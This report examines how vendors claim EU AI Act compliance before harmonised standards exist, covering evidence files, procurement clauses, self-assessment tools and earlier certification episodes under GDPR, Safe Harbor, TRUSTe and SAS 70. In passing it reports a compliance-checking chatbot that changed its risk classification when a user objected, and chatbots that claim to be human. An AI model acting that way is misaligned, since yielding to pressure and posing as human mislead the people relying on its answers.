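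The second test comes closer to identifying the cause. The vendor takes texts that it didn't use in training, swaps the gendered words and runs them through the software again. The applicant's qualifications haven't changed, so if the software extracts different skills, it is reacting to gender. Forster and colleagues would also set thresholds beforehand. Serious failures would block the result until someone corrects them, while the system would log smaller differences and take them into account later.

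The vendor would then write down why it chose these tests and what they miss. For example, swapping "he" for "she" doesn't measure how the tool treats older applicants or people with gaps in their CVs because of illness.

The Act doesn't prescribe particular tests, so the evidence in the table is only an example of what a careful vendor might collect. The last column gives the standard or draft that the vendor would compare that evidence with.

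| Duty | Evidence for the CV-ranking tool | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9: risk management | A list of harms, such as rejecting qualified applicants, with reasons for accepting the remaining risk | prEN 18228 |
| Article 10: data | Where the CVs came from, which countries and occupations they cover, and the bias tests with their limits | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 |
| Article 12: logging | A log from which a reviewer can reconstruct one applicant's score | prEN 18229-1 |
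| Article 13: instructions | Error rates for different groups, known weaknesses and uses to avoid | prEN 18229-2 |
| Article 14: human oversight | A trial in which recruiters receive some deliberately bad rankings, with the share they correct | prEN 18229-3 |
| Article 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Error rates against limits set beforehand, and results for odd CV layouts and hidden text meant to raise a score | prEN 18282, for cybersecurity |
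| Article 17: quality management | A clause-by-clause comparison of the certified management system with the European standard | EN 18286 |

The vendor can finish the last row now, because the Commission has cited EN 18286. The vendor may have to rely on its own method for accuracy for a long time, because the accuracy project on Luxembourg's July 2026 list concerns computer vision and is of little use for a tool that reads text.

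All of this goes into the technical documentation that Article 11 requires, along with the version of the tool and the date of each test. The vendor can then carry out the internal-control procedure itself. Paperwork alone would be a poor basis for that procedure. Forster and colleagues cite earlier work in which technical tests during an audit exposed robustness problems and problems affecting particular groups of people that a document review could miss.

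### What a customer can put in the contract

An employer that uses the tool has its own duties as a deployer and can't transfer them to the vendor. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* warns staffing companies that this holds "even if the platform vendor says otherwise". But the employer can use the contract to get the evidence behind the vendor's claim.

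The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) offer public buyers a starting point. They are a working document without official status. Under these clauses, the supplier must:

- test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and on request in the buyer's own environment;
- hand over technical documentation from which the buyer or a third party can assess compliance with the clauses;
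- carry out its own conformity assessment before delivery, and another after any substantial modification;
- correct the system immediately if it has reason to think that it no longer conforms, and inform the buyer;
- cooperate with an audit once a year or after a substantial modification.

The buyer may hire an independent auditor and publish the auditor's conclusions. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit shows that the supplier has failed to meet its obligations. A supplier that doesn't fix the defects by the deadline is in default.

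A buyer that signs these clauses as they are leaves the most important decision, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, to the supplier. The annex for required accuracy levels is blank. An employer buying the CV-ranking tool should fill it in, for example with the maximum share of qualified applicants the tool may reject, overall and for each group the employer can lawfully test. The employer should also ask for the quality management documentation, where the clauses require the supplier to record its substitutes for harmonised standards.

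The clauses also may not cover the buyer against a discrimination claim from a rejected applicant, because the supplier's indemnity is limited to claims over intellectual property, data protection and "equivalent rights". Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the 2025 update as minor and its official commentary as little help in fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract. The light version of the clauses would be the wrong choice for a CV-ranking tool because it is meant for systems that are not high-risk. It leaves out quality management, conformity assessment and the right to audit, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement*.

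Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* notes that private companies can use the clauses too. A small employer with a monthly subscription probably won't get audit rights from a large vendor, but it could still ask for the dated and signed test reports, advance notice of new versions, and a right to cancel if the vendor withdraws its compliance claim.

### A claim that the evidence would support

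If the certificate is all the vendor has, it can say: "Our AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, and we are preparing our CV-ranking tool for the AI Act." If it has completed the file and its own assessment, it can say considerably more:

> "On 1 December 2026 we assessed version 4.2 of our CV-ranking tool against Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to it from 2 December 2027. We concluded that it meets them. The EU has not yet cited standards for the tool itself, so we used the methods described in our technical documentation, which customers can read on request. No outside body has assessed the tool. Our ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only our management system."

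This is less catchy than "AI Act compliant", but it covers all five questions, and customers can see which methods the vendor used and decide whether they agree with them.

The vendor needs to revise its claim whenever the Commission cites another relevant standard. It would compare the standard with its file, clause by clause. Where its own test already does what the standard requires, it only has to update the reference. Kovrr expects that with good records, the whole transition will only involve substitution.

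That seems optimistic for bias and accuracy. If the new standard requires results by age and the vendor has never collected applicants' ages, it would have to find suitable data, run new tests and perhaps retrain the tool. Otherwise, it could keep its own method but would have to defend it without a presumption of conformity. Retraining would also make the accuracy figures in the instructions for use out of date, and the assessment of version 4.2 wouldn't cover the new version.

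## How reliable are the checks that vendors run on themselves?

Most vendors of high-risk AI will assess their own products, so a statement like "we assessed version 4.2 and concluded that it meets the Act" is only as reliable as the vendor's own work. Nobody yet knows how often such assessments are wrong, because the Annex III duties don't apply yet and so researchers have hardly any formal assessments to examine. The nearest evidence comes from studies of online compliance checkers, of benchmark suites that score AI models, and of one voluntary self-certification. This evidence suggests that self-checks can find real faults in a product but are a weak basis for claiming that it complies.

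A vendor checking its own compliance can put its product in the wrong risk class, test a property that the law doesn't cover, or test the right property badly.

### Online checkers and the risk class

A small company without a lawyer may well start with an online compliance checker, usually a free website that asks about an AI system and returns a risk class and a list of duties. The one on artificialintelligenceact.eu had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 such tools and studied the 12 that remained after excluding those that were inaccessible, little used, purely informational or based on early drafts of the Act. Eight are questionnaires, including one from the European Commission. Two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as a model's documentation.

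The researchers then invented six cases: emotion recognition at work (which the Act bans), a CV-screening tool, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. They ran each case through the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports.

All eight questionnaires produced a risk level and some obligations. Only four determined whether the user was a provider or a deployer, although the obligations depend on this. Some questions also led to wrong answers. The TÜV Risk Navigator put anyone who ticked "real-time biometric identification" in the prohibited class, though the ban concerns police use in public places. A private company using such a system could continue only by falsely ticking "none".

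The chatbots were less stable. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk because the user objected. The user was right, but a vendor could also object to a correct answer and get a lower classification. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

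Ten of the 12 checkers covered the bans in Article 5 and the high-risk classification in Article 6. Only four or five covered any given article from 9 to 15, and the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered none of them. A vendor of a CV-ranking tool can easily tell that its product is high-risk, so it needs help with the requirements on data, logging and accuracy, which most of the checkers don't cover.

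Their reports were also vague. In the average report, 65% of sentences contained a word that signals doubt or a condition, such as "may". The figure was 49% for the CV-screening case, and averages for individual tools ranged from 34% to 92%. Tao and colleagues also found that, on average, 84% of sentences with words like "must" and "should" gave the user no instruction to carry out. That overstates the problem a little, because it excludes sentences that merely name a duty, such as "You need to follow these transparency obligations". Counting those as instructions lowers the figure to 33%. The reports mostly list a vendor's duties without explaining how to meet them.

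The study gives no error rate for risk classification because the researchers did not establish the legally correct answer for every output. Their coverage figures show whether a tool addresses an article, not whether what it says is correct. Uncertain wording can be appropriate when the answer depends on facts the tool doesn't have. The 18 articles they looked for leave out Article 17 on quality management and Article 43 on conformity assessment, so a vendor can't use the study to choose the checker that would best prepare it for internal control. The researchers first inspected the tools in September 2025, before the Digital Omnibus changed the law.

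### When a score measures something else

One of the 12 tools, COMPL-AI, tests AI models directly. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI released it in October 2024. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) derived technical requirements from the Act's articles and the six ethical principles in its preamble, then matched each requirement with existing or new benchmarks. Each benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1, and the tool combines the scores using simple averages. The researchers tested 12 language models.

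For example, Article 50(1) requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI. The researchers turned this into a requirement that the model deny being human. They generated 74 scenarios with yes-or-no questions, some straightforward and some deliberately misleading, and measured how often each model answered correctly. Claude 3 Opus scored 1.00 and Yi-34B Chat scored 0.36.

The duty is to inform people that they are talking to an AI, whereas the benchmark tests how a model answers when someone asks. A shop could comply by putting a clear notice above its chat window, even if the chatbot ran on Yi-34B Chat. Another shop could give Claude 3 Opus a human name and a photograph, and most customers would never think to ask. The benchmark therefore doesn't settle whether a product complies, but it is still useful because a chatbot that claims to be human can undo the effect of a notice.

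The same problem affects the rest of the suite, because the researchers tested models without the products built on them. They found nothing to test for human oversight, which depends on the whole system. One fairness benchmark measures whether a person's sex affects a model's judgement of their income. A vendor that builds a CV-ranking tool on a model that scores well there still doesn't know how the tool treats women, because the outcome also depends on the vendor's instructions to the model, its data and its cut-off for rejection.

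Some of the scores contain almost no information. Every model got 1 for protecting personal data, because the test couldn't detect memorised data in any of them, and 0 for traceability, because none came with a built-in watermark. Both results went into the overall averages.

Guldimann and colleagues wrote that without compliance standards they could not conclude from their scores whether a model complies, and that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software. They still concluded that none of the models was fully compliant, mainly because the developers had disclosed too little about how they trained the models.

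The publicity was less careful. INSAIT (2024) announced the "first compliance-centered evaluation" of public models and said that several fell short of regulatory requirements. Reuters' *Exclusive-EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* (2024) reported low scores alongside the maximum fine of 35 million euros or 7% of turnover, although none of the Act's duties applied yet and nobody had set a pass mark. Reuters also reported that Claude 3 Opus had the highest average on the public leaderboard, 0.89. In the paper it scored 0.82, second to GPT-4 Turbo, so even the ranking apparently depended on how the results were combined.

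The European Commission welcomed COMPL-AI as "a first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements, although the Commission can't verify external tools. LatticeFlow AI's website presents this as "Welcomed by the EU AI Office", beneath a line describing the tool as the first framework to evaluate compliance with the Act. INSAIT later ran a headline announcing that a study had found "EU AI regulatory flaws" in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

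ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt their *COMPL-AI* suite. According to its code repository, they are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy or that models may have seen in training. They also plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, so a vendor that quotes a COMPL-AI score has to say which version it used.

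A developer that chose benchmarks for their popularity would cover that code poorly. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the code lists. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI on its own. Six public benchmarks are a small sample, and developers run other tests too, but a model could do well on all six without being tested for these risks.

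Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) describe a newer suite, the Systemic Risk Index, in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They chose 19 public benchmarks to match four risks in the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; and loss of control. They reworded the questions and also placed them in simulated work settings, so that a model couldn't rely on having memorised the originals. They scored 18 models on both their average answer and their worst answer to each item. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower, and a developer could truthfully publish either score. A human reviewer judged that only 83% of a sample of the reworded questions still tested the same harm.

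Users of the index can also choose how much a model's general capability should lower its grade. The formula is

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is capability on a scale to 100, and w is the weight the user gives to capability. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 gets 80 if w is 0 and about 57 if w is 0.5. Its behaviour in the tests is identical in both cases. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

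### A complete self-certification

A vendor can check its own product more thoroughly than a questionnaire or a general benchmark would, because it has the system and the data and can fix what it finds. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried this kind of check on the software behind RIOT, an art installation that shows a film whose plot changes with the viewer's facial expression. The original software was no longer maintained, so they rebuilt it, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

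They used the AI Assessment Catalogue of the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It is a long, structured questionnaire with six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each criterion, the assessor collects documents and measurements and uses them to argue that the system is good enough. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the EU finished the AI Act.

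Autischer and colleagues examined only reliability and fairness, both of which they had initially rated as medium risk. They had given other dimensions the same rating but didn't have time to examine them.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% (validation images) | 68.19% (test images) |
| Confidence in its predictions | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy, a measure of uncertainty | 1.38 | 0.53 |
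| Accuracy for women and men | No data | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Accuracy by race | No data | Caucasian nearly 70%, Asian 67%, African-American 62% |
| Accuracy for people under 70 | No data | Over 68% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | No data | 45.61% |

The old documentation reported little besides the system's accuracy, which was 54%. The system had to choose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, so guessing would have achieved 25%. Only when the researchers tested the software did they find that its confidence was about 27%. Its entropy was 1.38, close to the maximum for four options of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), so it was giving nearly equal weight to every emotion. An operator who wanted to discard the doubtful results would have had trouble identifying them.

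The documents also contained no information about the people in the training images, so nobody could measure fairness. The researchers used software to estimate each person's race, sex and age, and found that the images were mostly of Caucasian and middle-aged people. They added another dataset, simulated poor lighting and head coverings, and trained a much larger network. A reviewer who read only the old documents could have missed the need for these substantial improvements.

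The accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the 14-point gain isn't a direct comparison. The researchers trained the old model with a method that ignores the overall size of its outputs, which may explain part of its low confidence. The new system may also be overconfident. If the 78.7% is an average over all the test images, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by about ten points.

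The result for people aged 70 and over matters most for judging self-certification. It is more than 22 points below the figure for younger people, yet the researchers concluded that the system met the fairness criteria. Their reasons were that they couldn't find more images of older people and that the installation isn't mainly for them. They also published the figure and wrote that the system would need a fix before it could be certified for other uses. This seems reasonable for an art installation. But a vendor that wants to sell a hiring tool could use the same reasoning to decide that a gap for older applicants is acceptable.

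Autischer and colleagues conclude that the process improved the system but did not establish compliance with the Act. It left four dimensions unexamined, the catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not one of the Act's assessment procedures. For emotion recognition, the Act would not allow the provider to assess itself while the standards are missing.

### What finished standards would fix

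Finished standards would do little to reduce misclassification. They describe how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but Article 6 and the annexes determine which systems are high-risk. A vendor that wrongly decides its product isn't high-risk has no reason to consult the standards. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, which include practical examples, should help more, and so would authorities asking to see a vendor's reasoning.

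Standards should help most with choosing what to test. If a cited standard says which kinds of error and bias to measure, a vendor that wants the presumption of conformity can't substitute a convenient benchmark. But a general standard can't anticipate every product. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, describe a bias test of a customer chatbot at Banque Internationale à Luxembourg. They began with seven demographic categories and ended with eleven after working with the bank's staff, who sketched more than a hundred test cases in three languages. Thousands of test runs found no open discrimination. They did show that the chatbot's safety filter blocked some requests as inappropriate while letting through equivalent ones from other communities, which the testing software had not been designed to look for.

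Standards would partly fix the problem of badly done tests. They could require separate test data, results for each group and a written reason for every exclusion. Those rules would have made the weak result for older faces hard to hide, but it might still have counted as a pass. Buscemi and colleagues report that experts haven't agreed on thresholds for bias, robustness or accuracy in most settings, and expect much of the assessment to rest on judgement. A standard can't supply the expertise this takes. When the same group tested an Italian start-up's data-protection software, they had no data-protection specialists, so they had to assume what the correct answers were. The start-up paid the computing costs, which limited how much they could test.

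## What happened when companies claimed privacy compliance before certification existed?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provided for certification years before any company could obtain a certificate. The law, which governs how organisations handle personal data, was adopted in 2016 and began to apply on 25 May 2018. *Article 42 Certification* allows an organisation to ask an independent body or a data protection authority to certify how it handles data, against criteria that the authorities have approved. Certification is voluntary and doesn't reduce the organisation's responsibility for complying with the law.

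In *Certifications, Seals and Marks under the GDPR* (2017), the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), an industry-backed policy group, had asked for broader certification, covering products, systems, services, single processes and whole privacy programmes.

### Certificates that nobody could have issued

By spring 2018, some companies were already calling themselves GDPR certified. In Digiday's *GDPR scrambling has spawned a swell of data protection 'charlatans'*, Chad Wollen of the advertising-technology firm Smartpipe pointed out that the certifications mentioned in the law did not exist yet, so these companies could only have certified themselves or asked a lawyer to check their work. People could also take an online exam and receive a document saying they were certified. One data protection trainer made a selling point of honesty by writing "Not GDPR certified because nobody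 is" on LinkedIn.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took the same view. Nigel Houlden, its head of technology policy, said, "If anyone tries to tell you they're GDPR-certified, they're lying." He was speaking at the trade conference Infosecurity Europe, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In Vumetric's *GDPR* (2018), a news item about the talk is dated 8 June 2018, two weeks after the law began to apply.

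Houlden could call every such claim false without looking at how any company handled its data. Claims to be "compliant" were different. Houlden said organisations could work towards compliance, and that the ICO might draw up a list of requirements for them to follow. A company that could show it had followed such a list might be better off after a data breach.

IPVM (2018), a trade publication on video surveillance, wrote in June that manufacturers were using the GDPR heavily in their marketing while their products and practices stayed much the same. It complained to the ICO about face recognition at the security trade show IFSEC. Several vendors had told IPVM they would delete the data after the show, but IPVM argued that this didn't make it lawful to scan people without their consent. By August the ICO had opened an investigation.

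### Why official certification took four years

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted its certification guidelines for consultation on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. A year later, the UK's ICO still couldn't accept proposals for schemes because it was waiting for the final guidelines, as Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO invites enquiries from organisations considering developing a GDPR certification scheme* (2019) explains. The final version appeared in June 2019, but the EDPB didn't approve the first EU-wide seal, Europrivacy, until October 2022.

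Irene Kamara, a researcher at Tilburg University, attributed much of the early delay to unclear wording in the law and a lack of experience with certification in this field. In *4 GDPR-certification myths dispelled*, she also explains that the law provides for certifying "processing", meaning what an organisation does with personal data, such as collecting, storing or sharing it. An assessor looks at software as part of that activity but can't certify the software alone as GDPR compliant, which disappointed anyone who wanted a certificate for a product.

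The GDPR regulates what organizations do with personal data. Two employers might buy the same recruitment software. One deletes rejected applications after six months, while the other keeps them for ten years and passes them to a marketing firm. Only the first has much chance of complying. A vendor that sold the software as "GDPR compliant" was making a promise about data handling that its customers controlled.

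In practice the distinction is less clear. CNIL, the French data protection authority, writes in *Certifications and codes of conduct* (2026) that certification can cover a "product, service, or data processing activity". The accompanying map includes French schemes for training providers and for the skills of data protection officers, although the EDPB's guidelines exclude data protection officers from Article 42 certification.

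Even a genuine GDPR certificate doesn't establish compliance. Kamara describes it as evidence that an organisation has its "house in order" and has put real effort into meeting its obligations, but it creates no presumption of conformity. The organisation's contract with the certification body also obliges it to keep meeting the criteria while the certificate lasts. ISO certificates for information security or privacy management can help an organisation prepare, but they aren't GDPR certificates.

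### How many schemes and certificates exist now

The EDPB's official register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, had 17 entries in 2026, but only about ten were separate schemes. The rest were older versions of some schemes, and Greek and German decisions on how to accredit certification bodies. Three schemes have the status of a European seal: Europrivacy, the Dutch Brand Compliance scheme and the German EuroPriSe. Others are national or cover only a particular kind of work, such as cloud services.

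The number of certificates is harder to find. Europrivacy's public registry shows no total, and searches require at least three characters. Europrivacy's *Happy New Year 2026* (2026), a message from the scheme's owner, reports that certifiers issued "many more" certificates in 2025 but gives no number.

The market for GDPR certification appears to be small. In October 2025, three years after the Europrivacy seal was approved, Luxembourg's data protection authority accredited EY PFS Solutions to issue Europrivacy certificates. It added HACA Partners in February 2026, according to CNPD (2026), and has accredited three companies for Luxembourg's own scheme. In August 2026 the EDPB was still publishing a leaflet, *GDPR certification* (2026), to tell organisations about the benefits of a certificate, including customers' trust, easier compliance and proof of due diligence if something goes wrong.

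This could mean that companies don't much want the certificates or that they have had few places to buy one, and both are probably true. A company that pays for an assessment and regular audits still bears full responsibility under the GDPR, so the legal benefit is modest. The benefit may be growing for companies that send data abroad. In April 2026, the EDPB opened Europrivacy to companies outside Europe and approved a version that can serve as a legal basis for transferring data to them. Ziegler (2026), in *GDPR certification goes global, simplifying data transfers and compliance*, expects this to save companies a good deal of checking, though Ziegler chairs Europrivacy's board of experts.

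### When companies certified themselves

American companies had been certifying their own privacy practices for years before the GDPR. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection. In 2000, the EU and the United States began an arrangement called Safe Harbor. It allowed an American company to receive European data if the company declared to the US Department of Commerce every year that it followed a set of privacy principles. The department kept a public list of members. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015. A similar arrangement, Privacy Shield, replaced it in 2016, and the court struck that down in July 2020.

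The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought 39 cases under Safe Harbor, according to the Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges*. Of these, 36 were against companies that falsely claimed to take part, as *Claiming Privacy Shield Participation on Your Website* reports. The other three, against Google, Facebook and Myspace, concerned what the companies did with people's data.

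In 2014 the FTC settled with twelve companies, including the Denver Broncos and two other American football teams, over false claims of Safe Harbor certification. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions*, many of the companies had not held a current certification for more than five years, yet they still claimed membership in their privacy policies or displayed the Safe Harbor mark. The Department of Commerce had only recently changed their status on its list, so the list had apparently been out of date.

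The FTC's first Privacy Shield cases were against three companies that had never completed their applications. One of them, the printing company TCPrinting.net, had promised in its privacy policy to "remain compliant and current with Privacy Shield at all times". In December 2019 the FTC settled with four more companies. Two of them, Global Data Vault and TDARX, had let their certifications lapse and had also failed to do the yearly check that their privacy statements were true, according to Hunton's *Four Companies Settle FTC Allegations Related to Privacy Shield Misrepresentations* (2019). The FTC also sent warning letters in 2019 to companies that still claimed to belong to Safe Harbor, nearly four years after the court had struck it down.

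The FTC's *Privacy Shield and Safe Harbor Enforcement* lists 26 cases from the Privacy Shield years, ending with one against Twitter. Some of these cases involved more than whether a company was a member of the program. For example, the FTC accused Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, of sharing users' health information after promising to keep it private.

Most of the false claims were easy to prove, because an investigator could read a company's privacy policy, look for its name on the public list and compare dates. Finding out whether a listed company followed the privacy principles would have meant examining its databases, contracts and staff. The 36 cases are therefore weak evidence of how often companies broke the principles. In the 2014 cases, the FTC noted that a false claim of membership did not necessarily mean the company had mishandled anyone's data, according to Hunton's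 *FTC Announces Settlement with Twelve Companies*. A company could also renew its certification on time every year and still do a poor job of checking its own compliance.

### A seal from an outside company

Websites could also buy a privacy seal from a private company. TRUSTe, the best-known provider, awarded seals to websites that were open about data collection and gave people choices about it. It promised to review each certified company every year. The FTC accused it of missing more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and 2013, and of misrepresenting itself as a non-profit after it stopped being one in 2008.

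TRUSTe settled in November 2014 without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, regretted that the company had not lived up to "our own standards". The final order bans TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies or who takes part in its programmes (FTC, 2015).

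The FTC's case was about whether TRUSTe did the reviews it had promised. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, asked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it. Edelman matched about half a million of the most visited websites against TRUSTe's membership list from January 2006 and the list of a rival, BBBOnLine.

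Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address into each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. SiteAdvisor also tested for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
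|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman's test for whether a seal is informative comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief:

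P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | U) × P(U)]

Seeing the TRUSTe seal should raise a visitor's trust in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A well-informed visitor who saw the seal should therefore have lowered their estimate of the chance that the site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%.

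Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. If a seal is easy to get, the sites with the most to hide have a strong reason to get one. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves, while BBBOnLine evaluated them in more detail. The result for TRUSTe remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with web forms or downloads, which can fail more of the tests.

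The evidence in favour of BBBOnLine is much weaker. Only three of its sites failed, and the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimated difference was reversed. BBBOnLine's more careful process was also slow. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe's membership seems to have become worse as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 1.8% of its members in January 2000 did, and 3.4% of those in January 2006. The last figure is below 5.4% because it covers all 1,554 members, not just those among the most visited sites. Edelman had no test results from the earlier years and had to assume that sites had not changed much since.

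In its reply, TRUSTe (2006) objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err toward calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something before certification. It added that one of the four sites Edelman had singled out was on its member list only because of a database error. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that another of the four had held the seal for at least 13 months while sending its users hundreds of emails a week.

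TRUSTe's objection to being judged by SiteAdvisor's tests had some merit, because a site could fail them without breaking TRUSTe's rules, which set no limit on the number of emails or on bundled spyware. But a shopper who saw the seal on a registration page was unlikely to know that. TRUSTe's figures are compatible with Edelman's, because a review can improve every site that goes through it while the seal still attracts worse sites than average. The missed reviews can't explain Edelman's result, since the FTC's allegations begin in the year his data were collected.

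### Where the comparison with the AI Act holds and where it fails

Vendors are again using the word "certified" when hardly anyone could have issued the certificate. Parloa, for example, lists the AI Act among its certifications. ISO/IEC 42001 now plays much the same role that the ISO security and privacy certificates played under the GDPR. Official schemes may not replace private ones. In January 2026 the delivery company GOFO announced "GDPR-compliant data protection" based on a private seal, ePrivacyseal, which does not appear on the map of approved schemes in CNIL's *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026). GOFO's *ePrivacy seal certification* (2026) does name the systems and says that the certificate lists their versions.

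The GDPR has no CE marking and doesn't require a company to declare conformity before it sells software. Under the AI Act, the provider's own declaration is part of the official procedure, so nobody can dismiss every claim of compliance the way Houlden could dismiss every claim of GDPR certification in 2018.

Companies had to obey the GDPR from May 2018 whether or not they could get a certificate, so a regulator could check a claim of compliance against duties already in force. By contrast, the AI Act's high-risk duties start only in December 2027.

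The slow market for GDPR certificates is also a poor guide to how many vendors will follow the AI standards. Providers of high-risk AI have to go through conformity assessment anyway, and following a cited standard gives them a presumption of conformity, which a GDPR certificate doesn't provide. The GDPR experience is probably a better guide to voluntary seals for chatbots and other products that aren't high-risk, which vendors can sell without any assessment.

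The AI Act will have its own public list, the EU database of high-risk systems. Once registration is mandatory, a customer or an authority will be able to check within minutes whether a vendor has registered its CV-ranking tool as it claims. To find out whether the tool treats older applicants fairly, they will still need the vendor's test results and someone able to judge them. If authorities follow the FTC's pattern, most of their early cases will be about missing registrations and invented certificates.

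## What happened when cloud providers claimed security compliance?

Companies that rent cloud software hand their data to the provider. Few can test the provider's security themselves, so many ask for an outside auditor's report. Cloud companies began advertising these reports as proof of security before a suitable standard existed, and kept doing so after one was introduced.

### An audit report sold as a certificate

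The first widely advertised audit report followed Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote for a narrow purpose. If a company pays another firm to run its payroll, that firm's mistakes can end up in the company's accounts. SAS 70 set out how auditors should examine and report on the payroll firm's controls, which are the procedures that prevent or catch such mistakes.

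A Type I SAS 70 report covered whether the provider had documented controls for its stated objectives. For a Type II report, the auditor also tested whether the controls worked over a period of time. SAS 70 had no fixed list of controls, so one hosting company could ask its auditor to examine its backups while another left them out, and both could truthfully say they had a SAS 70 report.

ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* explains how the SAS 70 report became a sales tool. Data centres and cloud companies found that potential customers worried most about security, and that the report reassured them. Companies then began using it for purposes that had nothing to do with financial accounts, such as assuring a hospital that an outsourced pharmacy protected patients' privacy.

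Buyers encouraged these claims. Becky Sharpe, who ran a scholarship management company, said in Enterprise Systems Journal's *Security* (2010) that she had looked for a data centre with SAS 70 because her clients asked about it. She thought their IT departments understood its limits but treated it as a checklist item.

In June 2010 the research firm Gartner published the report "SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security, Continuity or Privacy Compliance". Gartner analyst Jay Heiser said that vendors who called themselves "SAS 70 certified" showed "either ignorance or deception". He thought a Type II report proved only that an audit firm believed the provider was effectively performing the controls it had paid the firm to evaluate. Gartner still thought such a report gave a very high degree of assurance about those controls. Datamation's *How Cloud Computing Security Resembles the Financial Meltdown*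 quotes Gartner's advice to read the assessor's written report and check what it covered.

The AICPA objected too. Chuck Landes, its vice president for professional standards, said he had no idea what "SAS 70 certified" meant. The institute intended the reports for a provider's existing customers and their auditors, who could compare the controls with their own needs. A prospective customer who saw only a badge on a website couldn't make that comparison.

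The criticism had some effect. Accounting Today's *Gartner Report on SAS 70 Audits Creates Confusion* reported that customers had started asking providers which "controls standard" their audits were based on, an awkward question because SAS 70 didn't contain one. After a journalist asked about them, NetSuite, which sells accounting software online, removed the word "certification" and a promise about the safety of customers' data from its website.

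In 2011 the AICPA replaced the SAS 70 standard with SSAE 16 and introduced Service Organization Controls (SOC) reports. SOC 1 kept the focus on financial reporting. SOC 2 covers up to five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. SOC 3 covers the same subjects in a form that a provider can publish. Customers could now ask for a report on the subject they cared about, and SCL's *Goodbye SAS70, Hello SSAE16* raised the question of whether contracts with IT providers should refer to SOC 2 or SOC 3 instead.

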